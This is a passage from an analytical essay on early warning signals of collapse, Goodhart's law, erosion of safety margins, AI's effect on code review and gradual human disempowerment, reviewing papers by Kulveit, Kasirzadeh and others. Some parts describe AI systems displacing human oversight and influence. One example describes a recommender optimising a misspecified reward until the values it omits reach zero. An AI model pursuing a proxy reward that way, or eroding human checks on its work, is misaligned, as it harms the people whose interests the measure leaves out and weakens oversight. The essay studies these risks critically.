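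Masuda tested the method on the grazing equation above, with random noise added. It raised the alarm before c reached 2.604 in 99 of 100 runs. When the pasture had room for only 2 units of vegetation, a case with no threshold, it raised no alarms in 100 runs. The usual approach, which scores how consistently variance rises, with 1 as the maximum, would have done worse. Its average score was 0.68 for the pasture heading for collapse and 0.87 for a system with growing noise but no threshold.

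Predicting where the threshold lies was harder. In the pasture model, 91 per cent of the estimates fell within 0.16 of the true value, but in a predator-prey model only 21 per cent came within a comparable margin. Masuda tested the method only in simulations, with 100 observations at each of up to 50 levels of pressure. At one observation a month, 50 levels would take more than 400 years. Using overlapping windows would reduce the data needed but also blur the signal.

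### Missed collapses and false alarms

Many collapses should come without any slowing down beforehand. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that shocks, random fluctuations and rapid change can all push a system out of a state that is still stable. In some systems, variance and autocorrelation even fall as the threshold approaches. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a simulated prey population that fluctuates less and less before it dies out.

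The warning may also appear only in a quantity that observers aren't measuring. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents simple models of collapsing ecosystems in which the usual indicators can fail to give warning. In one, which Boettiger and colleagues discuss, only the number of juveniles gave a warning, and only when the random disturbances hit juveniles alone. An observer who counted adults would have missed it. A ministry that tracks how many cases its offices close could similarly miss a fall in the number of staff who can still handle difficult ones.

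False alarms are common too. More variable weather makes a pasture fluctuate more, even if it is nowhere near a threshold, and a change of measuring instrument can make the measurements fluctuate more. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always give the signals but never undergo a sudden transition. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found that variability rose strongly before every known crash, but also on seven occasions when no crash followed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on data from real lakes rather than simulations and found them of limited use.

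Studies that start from known collapses make warning signals look more reliable than they are. Imagine 1,000 periods of history, 20 of which end in collapse. A signal appears before 16 of the collapses, and by chance in a fifth of the other 980 periods. A researcher who studies only the collapses finds the signal in 80 per cent of cases, but one who watches all 1,000 periods as they unfold gets 212 alarms, 196 of them false.

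The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the chance of a signal given a collapse with the chance of a collapse given a signal. It is named after the courtroom error of treating a rare match as proof of guilt. Studying only systems that collapsed can even create the signal, because a population that dies out by pure chance has often drifted downwards for a while first, and that run of low numbers can look like rising autocorrelation.

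The Pueblo study is open to this objection. Scheffer and colleagues dated each break by eye and tested only periods that ended in one. Their probability of 0.0038 is the chance that random series would show such trends, not the chance that a society with rising autocorrelation will break up. Estimating the latter would require comparable periods that did not end in a break.

Modern societies are also hard to test because annual statistics accumulate slowly. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise using at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation, which means a generation or more of annual data. Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, so there are only about four annual data points since then. Schweitzer and colleagues add that volatile social systems may have no equilibrium to return to, in which case the idea of slower recovery doesn't apply.

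Observations have to match the speed of the process that might fail. Payment systems and power grids produce thousands of readings a day, which could reveal that a network is taking longer to settle after small faults. Those readings are little help in detecting that a profession is losing its experienced members over twenty years.

Where it is safe, a small deliberate disturbance is a more direct test. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend such experiments because recovery speed is less affected by background noise. A hospital could switch off its scheduling software for an hour every few months and time the return to normal. A continued slowing of recovery would be worth investigating.

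### A claimed law for all intelligent systems

Truong and Truong (2025) argue in *Entropy Collapse* that diversity collapses suddenly, irreversibly and without warning in systems where popular options reinforce themselves. They take this very broad class to include AI models, economies and evolving populations. Entropy here measures how evenly a system is spread over its options.

Their central result concerns one rule for updating the shares of N options:

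new share of s = (1 − β) · P(s)^α / ΣP^α + β/N,

where P(s) is the current share of option s and the sum runs over all options. The exponent α sets how strongly popular options gain on the rest, and β is the portion of fresh material, spread equally over everything. Close to an even spread, each step multiplies a small imbalance by (1 − β)α. The imbalance dies away if this number is below 1, so the threshold is α = 1/(1 − β). With 50 options and β = 0.003, that is about 1.003. Just above it, one option ends up with about 82 per cent. For this rule, the threshold and the sudden jump are both correct.

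The same calculation contradicts the claim that there is no warning. As α nears the threshold, the multiplier approaches 1 and imbalances fade more slowly, which is called critical slowing down. With β = 0.003, a small imbalance takes about 9 steps to shrink to 37 per cent of its size at α = 0.9, and about 330 steps at α = 1. Truong and Truong argue that slowing down precedes only continuous changes, but the pasture and the yeast both recover more slowly before a sudden collapse.

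The loss of diversity can also be reversed. At α = 1 the rule mixes the current shares with an even spread, so diversity returns from any starting point, though it takes hundreds of steps. Lowering α from 1.003 to 1, a cut of 0.3 per cent, is therefore enough to restore it, whereas the farmer had to reduce grazing by almost a third.

The evidence is also much narrower than the claim. Truong and Truong repeatedly trained a small language model, with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, on its own output under 92 combinations of settings. Diversity did collapse, but at a threshold about 15 per cent higher than the formula predicts. They attribute the difference to the model's small size, but they fitted the constant in their correction for size to that same difference. The formula also assumes that fresh data contain every token equally often, which is not true of human writing.

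For economies, they chose values of α and β to match the economist Mancur Olson's ranking of countries as flexible or sclerotic, so the agreement with Olson doesn't test the model. They acknowledge that nobody has measured these values independently, and that their exact results hold only for one family of update rules. A real test would be to measure α and β for a set of economies before checking which ones had stagnated.

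## How optimisation uses up safety margins

Optimisation pressure is sustained selection for a measured goal such as cost, speed or output, and it tends to remove whatever the measure omits. Safety margins are easy to cut because they consist of capacity, time or stock that sits idle in normal conditions and is useful only in a shock. For example, a farmer's accounts record the money that each extra animal on a pasture brings in, but not how severe a drought the grass could survive, although the last few animals use up most of that resilience.

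### What idle time is for

Imagine a benefits office with one official, who can settle one claim an hour on average. Claims arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a claim's arrival to its settlement is

T = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of claims the official can settle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. If 0.8 claims arrive per hour, the official is idle for a fifth of the time and a claim takes 5 hours. At 0.95 claims per hour, the same official gets through 19 per cent more work, but a claim takes 20 hours.

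The busier office also copes much worse with disruptions. If a computer failure costs a full working day, the office at 80 per cent clears the backlog in about four days. The office at 95 per cent needs about nineteen, because it has only a twentieth of each day to spare. If claims rise by 6 per cent, the average time a claim spends in the first office goes from 5 hours to 6.6. In the second, claims arrive faster than the official can settle them, so the queue grows until the surge ends.

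All this waiting happens because claims arrive irregularly and vary in how long they take. If claims arrived exactly on the hour and each took exactly an hour, the official could work without a break and nobody would wait. In a calm month, a manager sees a fifth of the wage bill going on idle time, with little to show for it. Some of that time may be waste. A large office with interchangeable staff can run closer to full capacity than a single official can, because somebody is usually free. But a cut lowers the wage bill by the same amount whether it removes waste or safety margin.

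### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law can operate without any cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a score as the true value plus random error. Suppose inspectors score schools this way, and true quality and error are independent and each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A school that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

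A school scoring 8 has an expected quality of 4, so schools with higher scores are still better on average, though they fall further short of their scores. That changes if, for one school in a thousand, the inspectors also add or subtract 10 points by accident.

| Minimum score | Average quality, ordinary errors only | Average quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
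| 3 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.07 |

With a cut-off of 6, about 98 per cent of the schools that pass do so because of a large mistake, and as a group they are barely better than average. A cut-off well above 10 would start to select for quality again, because all the large mistakes here are the same size. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that ever larger mistakes remain fairly likely, this recovery may never come. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows more generally that harder selection keeps helping if the error has a light enough tail. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, harder selection first raises the average true value and then brings it back to where it started.

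In that model, even extreme selection leaves people no worse off than random choice, apart from wasted effort. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It can do harm when the score tends to have large errors where the true value is low. For instance, schools that teach badly may have the most reason to drill their pupils for the inspection. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case like this in which the true value falls toward its minimum as the score rises.

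Competition for a limited resource is another route, and the one that matters most for safety margins. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. The example represents limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

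Suppose the two rewarded quantities start at 2 each and the two omitted ones at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention toward the rewarded quantities, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the rewarded quantities have reached 7.1 each and the omitted ones zero. The reward rises throughout, from 4 to 14.1. The system has no incentive to stop earlier, because moving any remaining attention from an omitted quantity to a rewarded one raises the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can exceed any given amount if an omitted quantity can fall far enough and no gain elsewhere can make up for it.

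*When is Goodhart catastrophic* assumes that every gain in one quantity requires a loss in another. A reader commenting on the paper objects that this is plainly untrue in the real world, where some changes improve several things at once. If the benefits office replaces a confusing form, for example, it saves money and serves claimants better. The result therefore applies best to organisations that have already removed their waste, and optimisation pressure pushes organisations to remove it.

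The size of the measure's error also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising a measure with any error at all could in theory be catastrophic, but the example in the proof is contrived, and more natural measures should do better. Employers can also limit how strongly they reward measured output. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that firms may pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and staff would respond strongly to bonuses, because bonuses for the measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest.

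### A forest with firebreaks in the right places

A planner who designs for safety can still end up with a fragile system. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and if there is a tree on it, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester wants to maximise the average number of trees left afterwards. A dense forest planted at random burns almost completely, but a forester who leaves lines of empty squares as firebreaks can plant many more trees. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time wherever each one helped most, and the resulting forests still covered more than 90 per cent of the grid, on average, after a spark.

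A forester who does this has to know where sparks usually land. In a simpler, invented example, a forest has 100 trees in two equal halves and enough firebreaks to divide it into ten blocks. The western half gets 98% of the sparks, so the best plan divides it into nine blocks and leaves the east as one. An average fire then burns 6.4 trees, compared with 10 if each half has five blocks. But if the weather changes and sparks land equally in both halves, an average fire burns 28 trees in the optimised forest and still 10 in the evenly divided one.

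Carlson and Doyle call this condition highly optimised tolerance. The system withstands the shocks it was designed for but is extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in its own design, such as a single tree growing in a firebreak. They suggest power grids and computer networks as examples. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that complexity mainly makes such systems robust but can also make them fragile.

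Design still helps, because fires in the optimised forests are much smaller on average than in random ones, and a forester can get extra protection by accepting a slightly lower yield. Carlson and Doyle also stress that their model does not realistically represent any particular system. Still, other designs can also depend on the future resembling the past. A hospital that lets software set its drug stocks from ten years of demand is prepared for the patterns of demand in those years, but may run short if they change.

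### Drift toward the boundary of safe work

Most organisations have no single designer, and their safety margins can disappear through many separate decisions. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers press for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures tend to move it toward accidents.

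Layers of protection can hide this movement. A dangerous plant usually has several defences against the same accident, so when one lapses, nothing happens and people may not notice. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Separately, managers had transferred it to the Zeebrugge route and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. People in different departments were each trying to save time or money, and none could easily tell how much of the safety margin the others had used. Rasmussen thought that in such a situation, preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident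 until somebody made another.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker later popularised the term "drift into failure" for this kind of process. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces the idea to Rasmussen's model.

Some organisations seem to resist the drift. A World Bank workshop in October 1989 concluded that "high reliability organizations" had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary, while management in many other industries had not kept pace with technology. Researchers often cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as examples. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. He expected people to use up any extra margin they were given, and thought working near a boundary everyone knows could be safer than demanding wide margins that erode unpredictably.

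Researchers choose such organisations for their good records, which weakens this reply because a good record can also come from luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the record of air traffic control, which handles enormous numbers of flights, but it could more easily explain the record of a plant that would have a major accident only once in fifty years even if badly run.

Accounts of drift, like many studies of warning signals, usually start from known failures, so investigators already know which small decisions turned out to matter. Rasmussen observed that people never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". An investigator will therefore find broken rules before almost any accident, but would also find them in firms that never had one. Rasmussen was arguing against blaming individual operators, but his point applies equally to blaming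 drift. A fair test would measure the margins of many organisations in advance and then check whether those with shrinking margins had more accidents.

### When AI speeds up one stage of the work

Software companies come closer than most to allowing such a test, because their systems log each stage of the work. A developer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and a colleague normally checks it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. The paper estimates that AI multiplied the company's output per developer by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The range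 can't be narrowed because part of the rise reached all developers at the same time.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, as Goodhart's law would most simply predict. The strain appeared in review, which the target left out. The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Reviewers spent less time on each pull request and passed some of the work elsewhere. If they had done neither, the queue would soon have grown without limit.

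| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number with a written human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no human had reviewed rose about ninefold.

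The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, the company has replaced one safety margin with another. However, these measures cover short periods and miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending, and developers chose when to start using the tools.

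The pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, as before AI agents arrived. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users accounted for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. Scientific American also reports complaints from some open-source projects that low-quality AI submissions take up their core developers' time.

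*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how far extra coding turns into finished software. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Full use of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

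Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two start out equally important and human effort stays the same, doubling the AI's output raises the final product by about 21 per cent. Multiplying the AI's output by ten raises the final product by about 26 per cent, which is roughly the limit however much the AI produces.

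This finding partly supports the worry about margins, because it places the pressure on the people who review and release software. It also counts against that worry, because those people evidently did not approve everything. Human review partly gave way at the company that He and colleagues studied, whereas the GitHub results are what one would expect if human checks were still slowing the flow of code. Such checks lose some of AI's speed but may also keep bad code out.

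Another possibility is that much of the extra code was never worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The study's only evidence on quality is ratings and downloads, and it does not cover enterprise software, which the company in the other study makes.

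## How replacing people with AI could weaken society's corrective feedback

A code reviewer corrects a process by rejecting bad code. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers can correct much larger systems by striking, voting or refusing orders, partly because those systems need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove that need, and that people could then permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

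### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer them deliberately by voting, boycotting and striking. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence, though less visibly, because companies and governments depend on their work and cooperation and so have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers likewise had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

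In the terms of system dynamics, these are balancing loops, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken each of them.

| What people supply | How it corrects institutions now | How AI could weaken the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Staff strike or leave a bad employer | The employer can run without them |
| Spending | Firms that ignore customers lose sales | Households have a smaller share of the money |
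| Taxes | A state that ruins its citizens loses revenue | Revenue comes from AI profits |
| Force | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Machines do the surveillance and fighting |
| Belief | Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them | AI systems keep spreading the ideas |

The next premise is that AI will reduce the need for people much further than earlier machines did. Power looms took over weaving but left people plenty of other work, whereas AI may compete for nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Firms will adopt AI because their rivals do. They can also copy software in minutes, while a specialist takes years to train. Firms must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for staff, but few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. This is a case of drift because it can happen without anyone wanting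 it.

People could lose influence even while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but the assistants' suggestions shape the result more than their users' values do, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person is still credited with it.

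Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. A company that profits from replacing staff can spend some of the money on lobbying for looser rules, which lets it replace more. Tobacco companies used a version of this reinforcing loop for decades. A fix in one area can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can again buy what they need, but they now rely on payments from a government that no longer depends on their earnings.

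This can happen while the economy grows. If a country's output grew by 8 per cent a year for twenty years while labour's share of it fell from 60 to 15 per cent, output would rise from 100 to 466 and workers' total income from 60 to 70. Everyone's pay could be higher than before, even though workers' share of the economy had fallen by three-quarters. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, the country is richer than ever, but AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

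### How strong is the oil-state comparison?

The best evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become more independent of their people and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, concludes that governments should pass one before they lose the incentive. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Gulf citizens are well off but have little say in government, so their countries are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution.

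Norway was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found oil, and it stayed democratic. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may do less damage where strong institutions come first. But even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries and police, so no existing country shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

The claim that people would lose their influence permanently has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more automation is not enough to establish it, because people must also lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes might still face elections, courts and foreign pressure. Influence could well be harder to recover than to keep, as with the overgrazed pasture, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much harder.

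### Small harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes another slow route to disaster, in which smaller harms could build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include manipulation, security breaches, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption, which people usually treat as social problems rather than threats to survival. Most writing on AI catastrophe instead imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity.

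The effect of such harms can grow faster than their number. Suppose a society can absorb any shock up to size 10, and the chance of a shock larger than x in a given year is 1/x². Its yearly risk of collapse is then 1 per cent. If each harm reduces the shock it can absorb by 1, five harms raise the risk to 4 per cent, and three more raise it to 25 per cent. The eighth harm adds much more risk than the first, but someone who looked at it alone would miss this because both harms are the same size.

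This example assumes that the harms never heal, and the hypothesis depends on that assumption. If the society repaired each harm before the next arrived, its risk would stay close to 1 per cent however many harms there were. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but leaves open how to determine where the critical threshold lies. The hypothesis therefore describes a way that societies could fail, but it can't yet be used to tell how close any society is to failing.

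The process Kasirzadeh describes ends in collapse, whereas a society whose people have been disempowered could go on working well. Disempowerment can also contribute to collapse, because people with less influence may be less able to make governments and companies repair the smaller harms in Kasirzadeh's account.

### The layoff trap

Both arguments are made mostly in words. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a mathematical model of the loop that runs through wages and spending. They ask why firms would keep laying off workers if everyone could see that laid-off workers spend less.

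Suppose five identical firms share a market. A firm that automates saves $20 million a year, but its former workers spend $50 million less, and all five firms share that loss equally. The automating firm bears only $10 million of the loss, so it comes out $10 million ahead. The other four lose $40 million between them, leaving the five firms together $30 million worse off. The table shows the change in one firm's yearly profit.

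| | No other firm automates | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its workers | 0 | −$40 million |
| It automates | +$10 million | −$30 million |

A firm earns $10 million more by automating in either column. All five firms therefore automate, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if none had. Foreseeing this gives a firm no reason to hold back, because its restraint would not stop the others. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole $50 million in lost spending. Two firms would also keep their workers, since each would bear $25 million of the loss from its own automation. With three firms, that share falls to $16.7 million and they automate. Firms automate when their number exceeds the lost spending divided by the saving, which is 2.5 here.

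The full model lets firms automate only part of their work. Each of N firms starts with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. A worker costs w and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers regain a share η of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income in this market. Each automated task therefore removes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

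of spending. Owners spend nothing in the market in the basic version. If a firm automates a share α of its tasks and the average across all firms is ᾱ, its profit per task changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2,

where k sets how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Since a firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of the average, it automates until α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. (Both results have to lie between 0 and 1.) The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms.

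In one of the paper's illustrative examples, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and displaced workers regain 30 per cent of the income they lost. If there are seven firms and k equals the wage, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their combined profit. The firms still earn more than they would with no automation, but they gain only about a quarter of the extra profit they could have had. Workers are also worse off than at 35 per cent, because more of them are out of a job.

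### Which policies would change a firm's choice?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether several remedies would change a firm's decision to automate one more task. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not it automates, so in the five-firm case a firm still gains $10 million by automating. A 50 per cent tax on profits still leaves $5 million of that gain. Three of the firms might agree to hold back, since each task that one of them automates saves that firm $20 million but costs the three a total of $30 million. However, any of them could gain $10 million by breaking the agreement, and the other two firms would automate anyway.

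Retraining and profit-sharing narrow the gap by restoring some of the lost spending. If displaced workers regained all their income, the gap would vanish, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. In the model, more capable AI widens the gap because each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but they all do the same and their gains cancel out.

The remedy that closes the gap is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the five-firm case, the tax is $40 million, so a firm that automates ends up $30 million worse off, which equals the group's loss. In the seven-firm case, the tax is 30 per cent of the wage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost spending and so the tax needed later. The government would have to measure automation inside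 firms, and a country that acted alone might drive some automation abroad.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) changes parts of this result by treating human teams as a fixed cost and AI as a cost that rises with use. Whether a team is worth keeping then depends on the firm's sales, which depend on other firms' payrolls. Firms may therefore keep their staff if they expect others to, and automate if they expect the opposite. An agreement or a credible public commitment could then work, because firms that trusted it would have no reason to break it. In *The Capability Transfer* (2026), by contrast, if all firms are alike, the tax is the same whether displaced workers struggle because they crowd into the same jobs or because their abilities have eroded.

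The basic model also proves less than the word "trap" suggests. It shows that firms can automate beyond the point that is best for their joint profits, but not that the economy will produce less. Every firm in the model keeps making and selling the same quantity, so the lost spending appears entirely as lower prices. Lower prices help buyers, but the paper's measure of welfare adds up wages and profits in money and leaves that benefit out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission when they add more productive AI to the model.

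### Where the money goes

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht objects to another scenario of AI-driven economic collapse by pointing out that when wages fall and profits rise, somebody still receives the income. Owners consume part of their profits and save the rest, and their savings can fund investment. Big cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which creates demand for work.

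The layoff trap includes owners' spending in an extension. The problem disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the same market, which is half in the seven-firm case and an impossible 250 per cent in the five-firm case. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that looking at a single market understates the danger, because laid-off workers also cut their spending elsewhere. But looking at a single market also overstates the danger, because money that owners spend elsewhere is counted as lost in the model.

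The effect on the whole economy depends on whether owners' savings turn into investment. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend all their wages and wealthy owners like to accumulate wealth. If policy does not respond, automation can cause a slump with high unemployment even as productivity rises. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by keeping employment full, but prices may rise in the early years, and interest rates may later reach zero before demand has recovered. Employment subsidies help with both problems because they lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome.

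*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Alex Imas, gives a more dramatic example. It first assumes that workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income, owners spend 20 per cent, and savings never become investment. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, output drops from 100 to about 52, even though cheaper goods slightly increase what people buy. This result depends mostly on the assumption about savings, since output would begin to shrink as soon as labour's share fell below about 57 per cent, with the same modest effect from lower prices. When Imas adds investment to the model, investment would have to rise from 15 to over 50 per cent of output to prevent a fall. He considers a contraction unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want, the change will probably be gradual and governments would step in.

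Governments may be less prepared than they could be for a shortfall in demand caused by AI. Bivens argues in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that they can treat it like any other shortfall, with monetary and fiscal policy. But he adds that the United States has weakened its automatic stabilisers, the benefits that pay out more in a downturn without needing a new law.

These replies are fairly convincing about demand, but they barely address the argument about influence. If owners and data-centre builders replace workers as the main buyers, firms can sell everything they make and still have less reason to make what workers want. Wider ownership would help with both problems. Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that gives everyone a stake in the growing income from capital, and cites Alaska's oil fund as a precedent. How much influence this gave citizens would depend on whether a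 government could withhold their share.

### Falling prices and new work

Lower prices can make up for lower wages, but only on the goods that AI makes cheaper. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 40 on rent and 60 on everything else. If its income falls to 70 and the price of everything else halves, it can buy exactly what it bought before. If the rent then rises to 50, it can't. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) describes how cheap output shifts spending toward things in fixed supply, such as land, so the effect on households depends heavily on who owns them. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find that displaced workers can lose twice, first when cheap AI lowers their wages and again if dominant AI suppliers use their market power to raise prices.

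New kinds of work would help more, because they would restore bargaining power as well as income. They have appeared after every earlier wave of automation, and the construction of data centres and power plants is creating some now. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. The past record is reassuring only if there are still valuable tasks that people can do better or more cheaply than AI, or that customers want a person to do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that enough of these tasks will remain, but this is a forecast about AI's abilities, and earlier automation can't show whether it is right.

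### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than either group. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which he thinks makes a single worldwide slide less likely. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's government controls both companies and public debate more tightly than the American one does.

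Jedlička himself proposes that society might change abruptly before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The reaction could stop the technology, or governments could suppress the reaction and entrench the existing order. He does not estimate how likely any of this is, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

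Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seem to have published a reply. Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate part of the criticism in their 2025 paper, which discusses strikes, protest and revolution as checks on power. They argue that AI would weaken these checks by replacing strikers and helping the police to predict unrest. They also expect countries that hold back on AI to lose out to competitors. Jedlička is right that they say little about how people would fight back in the meantime, but his examples don't show that resistance succeeds. The machine-breakers slowed the new machines only briefly. Hollywood's writers, whose demands in their 2023 strike included limits on AI, had more leverage because the studios still needed them.

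Resistance is a balancing loop with a delay, so much depends on its timing. It works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist. Those people can change the rules if their anger builds early, but a strike may not disrupt anything once AI has taken over most of the work.

In *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, Moosavihaghighi simulates the US economy with and without a government response. Simulated unemployment is 6.5 per cent by 2035 without intervention, compared with 4.8 per cent with AI taxes, retraining and employment quotas. Because the policies are inputs to the model, it can't show whether a real government would adopt them in time.

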